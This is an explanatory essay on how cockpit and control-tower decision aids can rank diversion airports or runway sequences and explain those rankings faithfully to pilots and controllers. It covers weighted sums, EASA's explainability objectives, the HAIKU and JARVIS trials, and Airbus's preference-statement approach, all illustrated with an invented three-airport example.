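# Explaining a machine's ranking of options to a pilot or operator who must justify the choice

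## What a pilot decides, and must justify, when a flight diverts

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination. In *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, Niermann, Küls and colleagues report that only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of flights in American and European airspace divert, a range they take from the literature because no official count exists. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), one of several organisations that have built decision aids for diversions. These systems evaluate or rank the options, and a human makes the choice. The captain is still accountable for the landing, whether he or she follows the ranking or overrules it. A control-room operator who acts on a ranked list of options has much the same responsibility. Both need reasons as well as a ranking, and they may have only minutes to find those reasons.

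Crews can prepare for some diversions, such as those caused by low fuel or by weather that prevents landing at the destination, because the flight plan already names alternate airports. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, describes the four kinds that European rules recognise. A destination alternate replaces the destination, and a take-off alternate serves a flight that develops a fault on departure. En-route alternates are along the route, for technical defects or incidents in the cabin. A reduced contingency fuel alternate is for a flight that reaches a set point on its route without enough fuel to go on. The crew briefs the planned alternates before departure and monitors their weather in flight. But a hydraulic failure or a heart attack can happen where none of them is within reach, and then the crew has to find an airport while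 flying the aircraft.

### Gathering the facts

The crew first decides whether to divert, and then where to go. Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight experienced pilots for *Resilience Through Appropriation*, and much of what the pilots said concerned the work of gathering information. The crew gets weather information from air traffic control, the pre-flight briefing and the aircraft's own radar. On an Airbus, a display called ECAM lists what has failed, and the crew matches each fault with the written procedure for it. The crew calls the airline's operations staff by satellite phone with questions about passengers. These are six sources, not counting approach charts, and Niermann and colleagues point out that no central place in the cockpit combines them. One pilot described reading the weather off tiny printed slips and calling up charts one by one, so that "you forget or you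 simply overlook things". Another thought that modern aircraft had improved enormously in this respect.

The list of facts that can matter in a diversion is open-ended. All eight pilots mentioned weather. Some added distance, fuel, the number and size of runways, free parking positions, the political situation on the ground or ground transport to the original destination. One said that if the landing gear would not come down, he would want to know whether the airport's fire service could evacuate an aircraft with 180 people on board. He doubted that any system could cover every consideration of this kind.

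Faults also change what the aircraft needs from an airport. An engine failure lowers the crosswind in which it can land, and a flap failure increases the landing distance. One of Paul and colleagues' test scenarios involves a jammed rudder, which limits an Airbus A320 to 15 knots of crosswind on landing. An airport with an 18-knot crosswind, acceptable before the fault, is then no longer an option.

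### FORDEC and the clock

Many European airlines teach their pilots to make such decisions in a fixed order. The procedure came out of a working group on crew training that Lufthansa and DLR set up in 1992, and Hörmann (1994) presented it in *FOR-DEC*. The letters stand for six steps, and Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams*, list a question for each: facts (what is the matter?), options (what could we do?), risks and benefits (what are the reasons for each option?), decision (what are we going to do?), execution (who does what and when?) and check (is everything still all right?). The hyphen, which most users have since dropped, marked a pause for the pilot to ask whether anything essential was missing. German nuclear power plants also require the method in exceptional occurrences.

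FORDEC is meant to stop a crew from clinging to its first idea. Soll and colleagues open with Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378, which left Crete for Hanover on 12 July 2000 with a landing gear that would not retract. The extra drag increased fuel consumption, and the crew chose Vienna as its alternate. The copilot's calculations then showed less fuel than expected, but the crew kept to Vienna and passed over nearer airports. The engines stopped, and the captain glided to a crash landing about 600 metres short of the runway. A few people suffered minor injuries. The Austrian report listed the failure to develop alternative strategies as one of the causes.

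It is unclear how much FORDEC helps, despite its popularity. Soll and colleagues found no study that had evaluated any such model in everyday flying. All 14 pilots who answered their questionnaire had used FORDEC successfully, but eight thought it rather counterproductive when time was short or the solution was obvious. An A320 captain had already told them that pilots use it "rather as a justification of a decision", which suggests that some crews choose first and fill in the steps afterwards.

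Simulator evidence is more favourable. In *Pilots' Decision-Making under High Workload*, Gontar, Porstner and colleagues (2015) had 120 pilots fly an approach in which the nose gear stuck halfway and about 30 minutes of fuel remained. The pilots had to pick a runway for the second attempt, and the researchers later asked them how they had chosen it. Of the 108 pilots they could classify, 66 per cent had compared options and 34 per cent had not. Earlier work on fireground commanders had found that they made 58 per cent of their decisions without comparing options. Gontar and colleagues suggest that pressure to justify decisions is one reason for the difference, since a data logger stores what the crew decides, but they did not test this, and years of FORDEC training would explain the result just as well. The 66 per cent may also be too high, because the researchers counted both pilots as having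 compared options if either reported doing so.

Comparing options takes time. Niermann and colleagues report that the decision can take up to 20 minutes while the aircraft flies on at about 450 knots (840 km/h). In that time it covers 150 nautical miles, or nearly 280 km. Airports that were within reach at the start may no longer be, and better ones may have come into range without anyone looking at them. However, the 20-minute figure comes from a December 2021 simulator trial in which one pilot sat in an A320 cockpit and the other worked from a station outside it. *Simulator Study on a Spatially Separated Airline Crew* (Niedermeier, Papenfuß and Wies, 2023) describes the trial. Those pilots felt rather overwhelmed, according to *DLR Project NICo* (González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025), and two pilots sitting side by side may well be quicker. In the most urgent cases, Zhang and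 colleagues' interviewees said, they mostly just check whether the first available airport will do.

### Who asks for reasons

The other pilot is the first to ask for a reason, within seconds. Crews train to double-check information and challenge each other, and the FORDEC decision procedure gives a copilot a recognised way to speak up. The reason has to be short enough to say aloud and specific enough to dispute. "Vienna, because we have the fuel for it" works because the other pilot can calculate whether there is enough fuel.

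Next, air traffic control needs to know the destination, the nature of the problem and its urgency, but has little use for a comparison of airports. Controllers handle a Mayday call (immediate danger) differently from a Pan-Pan call (urgent, but no immediate danger) or an ordinary diversion. Urgency matters because an airport can refuse a diversion. According to the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, a Boeing 787 holding for Manchester on 21 December 2023 tried to divert to East Midlands, its nominated alternate, which refused it for lack of capacity. The crew went to Birmingham instead, broke off one approach because of windshear (a sudden change of wind near the ground), declared a fuel emergency and landed with less than the final reserve fuel.

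The airline has an interest in cost, aircraft and passengers as well as in safety, and it can ask the captain to justify a diversion during the flight or after it. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a captain who has had an engine shutdown and lands anywhere but the nearest suitable airport must send the airline's director of operations a written report, giving the reasons for judging the chosen airport "as safe a course of action" as the nearest one. The wording was unchanged in the copy that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US regulations, checked in May 2025. The captain therefore has to compare the chosen airport with the nearest suitable one, and a list of the chosen airport's merits would not be enough.

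An investigator reviews the diversion last, knowing the outcome and with access to the recordings, and can question a whole series of decisions. A Ryanair flight from Pisa to Glasgow Prestwick on 3 October 2025 is an example. *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (UK Aviation News, 2026) is one of the reports on it. Storm Amy prevented the crew from landing on two approaches at Prestwick. They asked to divert to Manchester, their preferred alternate since before take-off, but Manchester declined, apparently because of a communication failure within the airport. According to Dagens PS's *Ryanair-plan landade med nästan tomma tankar efter kommunikationsmiss*, a Swedish account of the AAIB's findings, the pilots did not consider their fuel low enough at that point to declare an emergency. They rejected Glasgow International because its weather was similar to Prestwick's, and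 flew to Edinburgh, where windshear ended a third approach. They then declared a fuel Mayday and flew to Manchester, where they landed with 363 kg of fuel, below the final reserve of 1,101 kg.

The investigators wanted to know why the crew had chosen Manchester, and the answer depends on which airport it is compared with. Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo*, a Czech report on the same findings, gives the captain's reason for not trying Edinburgh again: another windshear warning there could have left the aircraft without enough fuel to go anywhere else. An outsider can follow that reason and test it. The crew had no reason for rejecting Newcastle, which was nearer than Manchester, because they had not considered it. The investigators attributed this to workload and stress, and thought the early preference for Manchester might have contributed.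 A decision aid could have helped simply by showing Newcastle as an option.

Investigators also examine what pilots do besides choosing an airport. AAIB (2026) examined a Boeing 737 that diverted to London Stansted with a fuel leak in April 2025. Its findings concern an unfinished checklist and the pilots' decision to leave the affected engine running.

### Three airports and a weighted sum

An invented case lets us compare methods on the same numbers. A passenger falls ill over south-western France, and the crew can land at Bordeaux, Toulouse or Agen. None of the figures describes the real airports. The stop margin is the length of runway left after the aircraft stops.

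| | Bordeaux | Toulouse | Agen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 24 min | 20 min | 14 min |
| Stop margin | 900 m | 1,100 m | 250 m |
| Crosswind | 8 kt | 18 kt | 6 kt |
| Medical services | full | full | limited |

Each row is a criterion on which the crew compares the options. No airport is best on all four. Agen is the closest and has the least crosswind, but it has the shortest stop margin and the weakest medical care. Deliberating for 20 minutes would take longer than flying to Agen.

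To turn the table into a ranking, a decision aid needs weights. A weight is a number that sets how much a criterion counts in the total score. The simplest total is a weighted sum. The aid puts every criterion on a common scale, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

Here v₁ to v₄ are an airport's values on the four criteria, and w₁ to w₄ are the weights, which add up to 1. The ranking lists the airports in order of score. Paul and colleagues mention an early aid that used a weighted sum of eight parameters, including runway dimensions, distance and wind.

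Suppose that on each criterion the worst of the three airports scores 0, the best scores 1, and the other is scored in proportion. For flight time, Agen scores 1, Toulouse 0.40 and Bordeaux 0. For stop margin, Toulouse scores 1, Bordeaux 0.76 and Agen 0. For crosswind, Agen scores 1, Bordeaux 0.83 and Toulouse 0. Full medical services score 1 and limited services 0. With equal weights of 0.25, Bordeaux ranks first with 0.65, followed by Toulouse with 0.60 and Agen with 0.50. Raising the weight of flight time to 0.40 and lowering the others to 0.20 reverses the order, with Agen at 0.60, Toulouse at 0.56 and Bordeaux at 0.52, although the data about the airports are the same. A pilot who disagrees with a ranking may therefore be disputing the data or the weights, and needs to be able to tell which.

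A weighted sum also lets a good value on one criterion make up for a poor one on another, but no good value can make up for exceeding a safety limit. If the aircraft had a jammed rudder as well as a sick passenger, the 18-knot crosswind would rule out Toulouse whatever its score.

### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

Here, an explanation is the information a system gives the operator about why it produced a result. A justification is a set of reasons the operator can accept and repeat to others for preferring one option. An operator can have either without the other. "Bordeaux 0.65, Toulouse 0.60, Agen 0.50, all weights equal" correctly explains the equal-weights ranking, but it would be useless on the radio, and in a written report it would only raise the question of why the weights were equal. A captain could say that Bordeaux has the full medical services that Agen lacks and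 ten knots less crosswind than Toulouse, but takes four more minutes to reach. The copilot can check each part, and can object that four more minutes is too long for this patient.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the ranking. Suppose the aid ranks Bordeaux above Toulouse and displays "Bordeaux: full medical services". The statement is true, and a captain with a sick passenger would readily accept it, but it is the wrong explanation for the ranking because Toulouse has the same services. With equal weights, Bordeaux ranks higher only because of crosswind, which puts it 0.21 ahead, while flight time and stop margin reduce that lead by 0.10 and 0.06.

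The difference matters at the last step of FORDEC, the check. If the crosswind at Toulouse eased to 8 knots, Toulouse would move into first place. A crew that knows the real reason for the ranking will watch the wind, but one given only the medical reason has no cue to look again. Its trust in the display can then become overreliance, which means following the system when the crew's own judgement would have been better.

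When a ranking rests on badly chosen weights, a faithful explanation should discourage the pilot from following it, which is one of the explanation's uses. A captain can also justify a choice on grounds the system did not use. For example, a captain may prefer Bordeaux because the crew knows the airport, a criterion missing from the table. That can be a good reason to give the airline or an investigator, as long as nobody presents it as the reason for the machine's ranking.

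## What European regulators require of explanations, and trials of how much to show

European aviation law has no rule yet on what a diversion aid must tell the crew about its ranking. The most detailed official guidance is a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets non-binding objectives for companies seeking approval for systems that contain machine learning. EASA wants applicants to see early what it will probably expect of them, and says the guidance will change.

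EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. The right detail and timing depend on the reader, because a developer wants to know how the model works internally, whereas a pilot wants information that helps with the flight. EASA therefore separates operational explainability, for crews, controllers and maintenance engineers at work, from the explainability that developers, certifiers and investigators need.

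The main provision for investigators is objective EXP-09, which requires the applicant to provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the flight, the system's behaviour and its interaction with the crew. If the Ryanair crew that could not land at Prestwick had been using a diversion aid with such a recorder, investigators could have seen whether Newcastle was on its list, but they would still have had to ask the crew for their own reasons.

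### Levels of human-AI teaming

The need for explanation also depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA divides applications into three levels, each with two parts, and uses the word "teaming" only for Level 2.

| Level | Who decides and acts | What the user needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The person, with better information | Nothing beyond existing rules for flight-deck design |
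| 1B: cognitive assistance | The person, with help in choosing | Enough to use the output in a decision |
| 2A: cooperation | The system may decide and act on tasks agreed in advance; the person oversees it and can override it | Feedback on the system's decisions and actions |
| 2B: collaboration | Person and system pursue a shared goal and can reallocate tasks as they go | Enough to negotiate and argue about the solution |
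| 3A: advanced automation | The system; the person can override it when necessary | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B: advanced automation | The system alone | Nothing, because there is no user |

EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, adds a Level 0 for automated analysis with no link to decisions.

EASA lists an assistant that provides the best diversion option as an example of Level 1B. An aid that ranks Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen and leaves the crew to choose and fly the diversion would also be Level 1B. If it also selected Bordeaux and turned the aircraft towards it, with the crew able to intervene, it would be Level 2. EASA expects accountability to remain as it is today at both levels, so the captain would be accountable for a turn the system started.

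Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so it leaves out a weighted sum whose weights an engineer has set by hand. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August. It adds Level 3 AI and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and stored knowledge. In the slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller classes knowledge bases, expert systems and optimisation methods as symbolic AI. A ranking built from stored rules would therefore fall within the proposed guidance, but it is less clear whether a fixed weighted sum counts as AI.

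### What EASA wants the user to receive

Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, deal with operational explainability. The applicant must first identify which outputs need explaining (EXP-10), then present the explanations clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). The explanations must also be relevant, meaning that the person who receives them can use them to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate (EXP-12).

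EASA suggests six kinds of information that could help with this. One is the system's reasoning, including its steps and the weight it gives each factor. For the three airports, that would be the equal weights and Bordeaux's advantage over Toulouse on crosswind. Another is the source of the data, because two pilots may be using different weather sources. If the copilot has a newer report that gives Toulouse 8 knots of crosswind instead of 18, knowing the aid's source lets the crew find the disagreement. The other four are the recommendation's goal, the conditions the system took into account, any trade-off between risk, operations and cost, and the assumptions behind the system's training.

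Assumptions about training data would mean little to a crew during a diversion. They fit better under what EASA calls latent explainability, the understanding of a system that pilots gain in training and later use to interpret what it does. A pilot who already knows that the aid drops every airport where the crosswind exceeds the limit does not need a reminder in flight.

Under EXP-13, the applicant defines how detailed explanations should be, considering the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. EASA expects short explanations when time is critical and allows more detailed ones when workload is low. Users need enough detail to understand the result, but too much takes up their attention. They should be able to set the level of detail where the system allows customisation (EXP-14), and to ask for more (EXP-16).

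A user's trust in the system is a doubtful basis for deciding how much detail to show. EASA observes that a user who trusts the system might accept less detail, while one with little trust might request more. A designer who followed that pattern would give the least information to the crew most inclined to accept the ranking unexamined, and so most at risk of overreliance. EASA also points out that some explanations won't build trust, such as one that warns of a malfunction. That is a good reason to judge an explanation by the errors it exposes rather than by the user's confidence.

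EXP-15 concerns the timing of explanations. If a system is about to lower the landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because the aircraft's performance will change. EASA also says that in a time-critical situation the user does not need an explanation in real time and can have it afterwards. This makes sense for a system that has to act at once, but not for a Level 1B aid, where the pilot makes the decision and the other pilot may ask for a reason within seconds. An explanation that arrives after the turn towards Bordeaux might help with the written report, but it is too late to help the crew choose.

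Under EXP-17, the objective closest to faithfulness, the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA proposes ways to show compliance with the objectives on relevance and detail, but not with this one. A simple test for a weighted sum is to remove the criterion that the explanation cites and see whether the order changes. Bordeaux still leads Toulouse by 0.05 without medical services, but Toulouse leads by 0.16 without crosswind. The explanation "Bordeaux: full medical services" therefore fails the test, however clear and timely it is. A learned model is harder to test this way because the effect of removing one input can depend on all the others.

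EXP-18 and EXP-19 cover a system working outside the conditions it was built for. Crews need procedures for responding to a warning that this has happened or that confidence in the output is low, and they need to know about unsafe operating conditions early enough to respond. For instance, a model never trained on diversions with a jammed rudder should warn the crew of that when it ranks options for one.

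### From guidance to law

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, according to the EASA paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's web page describes the proposal as a response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, later than the three-month period reported in AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). In September EASA had still not responded to the comments. It plans a second proposal that would apply the general standards to individual fields of aviation.

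The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. Its requirements for high-risk systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, include risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. They apply to certified cockpit equipment only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. The manufacturer then has to comply with those rules.

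The relevant date for a certified diversion aid is therefore when the new aviation rules apply, which the AI Act's own timetable for high-risk systems does not set. In September 2026, EASA had not finished even the general specifications. A manufacturer might also argue that a ranking that only advises the crew is not a safety component, although a crew short of fuel or time may depend heavily on it.

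Developers are already building such aids. AVweb reports that EASA chose FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition at its September conference. The system helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Kairós says the system is meant to make its reasoning traceable. It also says the pilot still makes the decisions, which would put the system at Level 1. Traceable reasoning would help meet EXP-12, but a crew must also be able to follow the trace and judge the option in the time available.

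### Layered explanations in the Alicante tower

If the right amount of detail changes from moment to moment, a designer can prepare several versions of the explanation and let the user switch between them. HAIKU, an EU-funded project, took this approach. Its six use cases included a cockpit assistant for replanning routes, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes another, the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which helps controllers at Spain's single-runway Alicante airport by suggesting the order in which aircraft should land and take off.

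Construal level theory, proposed by the psychologists Trope and Liberman, is that people think about distant events in abstract terms, such as general features and goals, and about near events in concrete detail. An event can be distant in time, in space, socially, or because it seems unlikely. McDermott and Folds later used the theory to arrange information in military command systems into six levels. The first is a main claim that takes about 10 seconds to absorb. The second adds the main causes and takes about 30 seconds, and the third adds a fuller justification and takes about 5 minutes. The last is the complete data, which takes over an hour.

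Those times are too long for a control tower. The HAIKU team analysed the controllers' work, decided what information they needed and when, and fitted it to the levels. It then showed early prototypes to controllers and removed levels they did not need. Four remained:

| Level | What the controller sees | When | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before and during operations | Under 5 seconds |
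| 2 | The new sequence, with a brief reason | During operations | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to the change | During operations, on request | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Log of all changes in the session | Afterwards, for debriefing | 1 to 5 minutes |

The assistant calculates the sequence in two stages. A machine-learning model first predicts how many seconds each arriving aircraft needs to reach the runway. An optimisation program then combines these predictions with taxi times, pushback times and the required separation between flights. It searches for the order that meets the constraints the controllers supplied and lets the last aircraft finish using the runway as early as possible.

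In an invented example, arrival A can land at 14:03 at the earliest, departure B can take off at 14:02, and they must be two minutes apart. If B goes first, A lands at 14:04. If A goes first, B has to wait until 14:05. The assistant therefore puts B first. Then B's pushback runs late, so B cannot take off before 14:04. Keeping B first would now delay A until 14:06, whereas letting A land at 14:03 would allow B to leave at 14:05, so the assistant swaps them.

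A separate set of rules generates the explanations. At level 2, the controller would see "Expected time to use the runway: 14:03. 2' before B" for the arrival, and "Expected time to use the runway: 14:05. New #1: A" for the departure. The team considered several variations and chose the simplest. A controller can read such a line at a glance and compare the predicted time with their own estimate.

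However, these lines give the new order and times without the reason for the swap, which was the late pushback. The controller has to infer it or open level 3. The expected time cannot by itself justify the order, because the same calculation produced both. If the controller asks why B did not go first, the useful answer is that A would then have landed at 14:06 and the runway would have been in use for a minute longer. That answer would add only a few words, and the controller could check it.

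The reading times also fit the design better than construal level theory does. According to the theory, a controller should think most concretely about an aircraft that is about to land, yet the interface offers less detail under pressure and more after the shift. If the short messages work, it is because they are quick to read, and even they are concrete, since they give a clock time and a callsign. A designer could arrive at the same four levels by asking how long a controller can look away from the traffic.

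Controllers in the early sessions wanted to choose the depth of explanation according to traffic. They expected to need only the sequence and a brief reason when busy, and to look into the steps when traffic was calmer. Venditti and colleagues treat this as initial evidence for the approach, and planned a final session with a more realistic prototype for the end of 2025. They report no measurements of how quickly controllers read each level or how often they noticed a bad sequence, so the reading times in the table are design targets.

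The same layers would suit the diversion. Level 1 could list Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen in order. Level 2 might read "Bordeaux over Toulouse: 10 kt less crosswind, 4 min longer", which a pilot can repeat to the other pilot. Level 3 would show the weights and how much each criterion contributes to the lead, and level 4 would keep the log for the airline or an investigator. At 450 knots, the aircraft would fly 7.5 nautical miles in the minute allowed for level 3, and 37.5 in the five minutes that McDermott and Folds allow for their level 3. Agen is 14 minutes away, so five minutes is over a third of the flight there.

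### What the JARVIS study compared

The JARVIS project, also EU-funded, tested AIR-DA, a cockpit assistant that Collins Aerospace developed with Boeing. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the study, which DLR ran with 21 commercial pilots from 29 September to 30 October 2025. One research question was how much information pilots need about the AI to trust it sufficiently.

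Each pilot went through three situations in a simulator, once with the assistant and once without. During taxiing and take-off, AIR-DA followed the radio exchanges with air traffic control and helped with instructions and clearances. In cruise it helped the pilots stay aware of the situation and make decisions, and towards the end of the flight it helped them prepare for arrival and landing. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their strategic decisions, and examined their workload and situational awareness. Afterwards they asked the pilots how they had used the system and how much they trusted it.

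Each pilot serves as their own comparison, so this design can show what difference the assistant makes. To show how much pilots should know about the AI, the trial would also need to vary the amount of information between groups or runs, and CORDIS mentions no such variation. Pilots could say afterwards that they wanted more information, but a preference is weaker evidence than a better decision. Pilots also learn about a situation the first time they fly it, so the order of the runs matters. When CORDIS published its account, the team was still evaluating the data and had no results yet.

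DLR also expects the study to show how far such an assistant could support flights with only one pilot at the controls, for part or all of the flight. A lone pilot has no colleague to question the choice of Bordeaux or check the fuel calculation, so the explanation would have to make errors easier to notice than it does for a crew of two. The researchers could not find out whether it did by measuring trust.

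### Whether anyone can verify "appropriate detail"

A requirement is verifiable if different testers can apply the same procedure and agree on whether a system passes. "Appropriate detail" does not meet that standard as it stands. EASA acknowledges in the concept paper that explainability must be operationalised before it can be measured, and EXP-13 leaves the applicant to define the level of detail. An inspector can confirm that the applicant has defined the level and that the display conforms to it, for example by counting words or checking that level 3 is one click away. These checks do not establish whether the display includes the information the crew needs.

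The relevance objective is a better starting point because it refers to something the user can do. Suppose the aid has used an old wind report for Toulouse. A testable requirement might be that, within ten seconds of reading the level 2 explanation, at least 95 per cent of airline pilots can name crosswind as the reason Bordeaux ranks above Toulouse. A second could be that, when they receive the new report of 8 knots, the same proportion recognise that the ranking should be checked again. Airbus has a method for writing verifiable requirements of this general kind, which starts from the questions a pilot would ask.

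Such a test needs more pilots than most simulator studies have. If the true success rate were 95 per cent, the chance that all *n* pilots in a random sample succeeded would be 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches 59. A manufacturer would therefore need 59 pilots with no failures to show a success rate of at least 95 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If all 21 pilots in a study the size of JARVIS succeeded, the result would show a rate of at least about 87 per cent with the same confidence. It would also apply only to the scenario tested, and a diversion for a hydraulic failure might need a different explanation.

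Someone still has to choose the ten seconds and the 95 per cent, and that choice is a judgement about acceptable risk. Once the figures are fixed, though, an applicant can test the explanation before any passenger flies with it. People can judge only afterwards whether the detail was right on a particular night, with a tired crew and a failing system. The recordings under EXP-09 would help, but they would need careful reading, because if no crew ever opens level 3, level 2 may have been enough or the crews may not have had time to look further.

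## Airbus's preference rules: a ranking built from statements pilots can read

The equal-weights score for Bordeaux, Toulouse and Agen gives crosswind a weight of 0.25, and a pilot has no obvious way to tell whether that number is right. A pilot can much more easily agree or disagree with a statement like "of two equally safe airports, take the one with medical services". Engineers at Airbus have built a diversion ranking from such statements. Bernard, Méré and Nicolas (2022) call them preference statements in *Compact Preference Representation for Pilot Decision Recommendation* and intend them for decision aids in future commercial aircraft.

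A preference statement is a rule about which of two options is better under stated conditions. Bernard and colleagues give three examples for a flight with a sick passenger. A safe diversion is always better than one with degraded safety. Of two equally safe diversions, the pilot prefers the airport with medical services, unless the flight there is much longer. If neither airport has medical services, the pilot prefers the one with the shorter time to the nearest hospital. The system's knowledge base consists of such statements and the features and thresholds they rely on.

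### From a shortlist to a recommendation

When a crew has to divert, the system draws up a short list of airports, typically the closest few, including any that the crew identified as possible diversions before the flight. It calculates a flight plan to each airport, which gives quantities such as time and distance, and considers different ways of descending. It then converts some of these quantities into the qualitative features that the preference statements use. For example, if the designers have decided that a stop margin under 300 m is degraded, Agen's 250 m margin is labelled "degraded" and the other two airports' margins are labelled "safe". The system applies the statements to these features, ranks the airports and sends the pilot its recommendations with a justification for each. The pilot can accept the top airport, choose another, ask for an explanation or have the system consider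 more airports. Bernard and colleagues expect several rounds of this exchange in many real situations, including "what if" questions, and Airbus has a separate scheme for specifying the answers.

The reason for the diversion determines which statements apply. With an engine fire, flight time becomes the dominant criterion as soon as safety margins are degraded, and the system looks for the least bad compromise. If the destination has closed, the statements also cover ground support, passenger services and the effect on the airline's schedule. The system therefore needs the reason early on. *Designing The Interaction For Pilot Decision Assistance*, by Khait, Ardila-Torres and colleagues including Bernard, describes an Airbus conversational assistant and gives "For which reason?" as a suitable reply to "I would like to divert."

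Other researchers distinguish between emergencies in much the same way. *Emergency Trajectory Design* (Delahaye, Guitart and Feron, 2024) presents the SafeNcy project, in which a medical emergency calls for the nearest suitable airport with the right medical equipment, whereas a fire calls for a landing as soon as possible.

### The logic behind the statements

Bernard and colleagues adapted their language from cp-theories, a logic of conditional preferences that Wilson (2011), in *Computational techniques for a simple theory of conditional preferences*, sets out. A statement in a cp-theory has the form

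u : x > x′ [W]

Here u is a condition that both options must meet, x and x′ are two values of one feature, and W is a set of features to ignore. Under condition u, an option with x is better than an option with x′, whatever values the two options have for the features in W. They must be equal on every other feature. For instance,

safe margin : full services > limited services [flight time]

means that if two airports both have safe margins, the one with full medical services is better however long the flights take. Crosswind appears nowhere in the statement, so it applies only to airports with the same crosswind.

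If W is empty, the statement holds only when everything else is equal, which philosophers call a *ceteris paribus* preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* describes such preferences as the basis of CP-nets, a widely used way of drawing them as a graph. *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015) treats a CP-net as a cp-theory whose statements ignore no features. A CP-net rule about medical services could not compare Bordeaux with Agen directly, because they also differ in flight time, stop margin and crosswind. Real airports nearly always differ in several ways, so a usable diversion rule must be able to ignore some differences.

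Airbus relaxed the form so that a statement can combine criteria on several features instead of focusing on one, contain "or", and make limited use of numerical comparisons. Bernard and colleagues say that any cp-theory can be rewritten in their language, and that the language is well suited to processing the knowledge base in advance to save time in flight.

*Logical Conditional Preference Theories* explains that Wilson had already extended cp-theories in 2009 with statements that compare several features at once, by setting one combination of values against another. But those statements name fixed values, and "not much longer" is a relation between two flight times. Suppose it means at most 8 minutes longer, and flight times are whole minutes from 0 to 60. Writing this rule with fixed values would take 2,343 statements, one for each permitted pair of times, which is too many for a pilot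 to review. The phrase "at most 8 minutes longer" states the same rule in a form anyone can read.

### Ranking the three airports

Three simplified rules are enough to rank the airports in the invented example:

| Rule | Better option | Must be equal | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe margin rather than degraded | Nothing | Medical services, flight time, crosswind |
| Medical | Better medical services | Safety | Flight time, crosswind |
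| Time | Shorter flight | Safety, medical services | Crosswind |

With 300 m as the threshold, Bordeaux and Toulouse are safe and Agen is degraded. The safety rule therefore ranks both above Agen, although Agen is the closest. Bordeaux and Toulouse both have full medical services, so the medical rule does not separate them. The time rule puts Toulouse first because it is 20 minutes away and Bordeaux is 24. The ranking is Toulouse, Bordeaux, Agen.

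This kind of ordering is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary. The most important feature on which two airports differ determines which one ranks higher, regardless of any less important features.

The equal-weights score put Bordeaux first because of its lower crosswind. The rules ignore crosswind, so a one-minute difference in flight time would put Toulouse ahead whether its crosswind was 8 knots or 18. A pilot might well object to that, but can see from the rules where the disagreement lies without having to work out whether a weight of 0.25 is too low or too high.

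The conversion into "safe" and "degraded" needs more care than the rules themselves. Suppose Agen also had full medical services. It would rank last with a stop margin of 299 m but first with 301 m, because it is the closest airport. That two-metre difference would change each airport's equal-weights score by at most 0.001. No crew can predict a stopping distance to within two metres, so a display should at least warn the pilot when an airport is close to a threshold.

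A two-value label can also group problems that a pilot would treat very differently. If the aircraft had a jammed rudder and a 15-knot crosswind limit, a designer might label Toulouse "degraded" for its 18-knot crosswind, the same label Agen has for its short stop margin. The medical rule would then rank Toulouse above Agen, even though the aircraft can land within its limits at Agen but not at Toulouse. As with a weighted sum, the system has to remove airports outside a hard limit before it ranks the rest.

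An engine fire can reverse the order. If the fire degraded the margins at all three airports and flight time became dominant, the ranking would be Agen, Toulouse, Bordeaux. The pilot could follow the change because it comes from a different rule, and the reason that rule applies is stated.

### The deciding rule as the explanation

Each pair in the original ranking has one rule that decided it, and the system can turn that rule into a sentence:

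| Pair | Deciding rule | What the pilot could read |
|---|---|---|
| Toulouse over Bordeaux | Time | Both safe, both with full medical services; Toulouse is 4 min closer |
| Bordeaux over Agen | Safety | Agen leaves a stop margin of 250 m, below the 300 m threshold |
| Toulouse over Agen | Safety | Agen leaves a stop margin of 250 m, below the 300 m threshold |

These are contrastive explanations, which explain why one option ranks above another. Each is short enough to say aloud, and the other pilot can check it against the flight plan and the landing calculation. It is faithful as long as the system builds the sentence from the rule that ranked the two options.

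Under these rules the crew has to watch for delays more than for changes in the wind. If traffic delayed the landing at Toulouse by five minutes, Bordeaux would become the better choice. A change in Toulouse's wind would matter only if it pushed the crosswind above the aircraft's limit.

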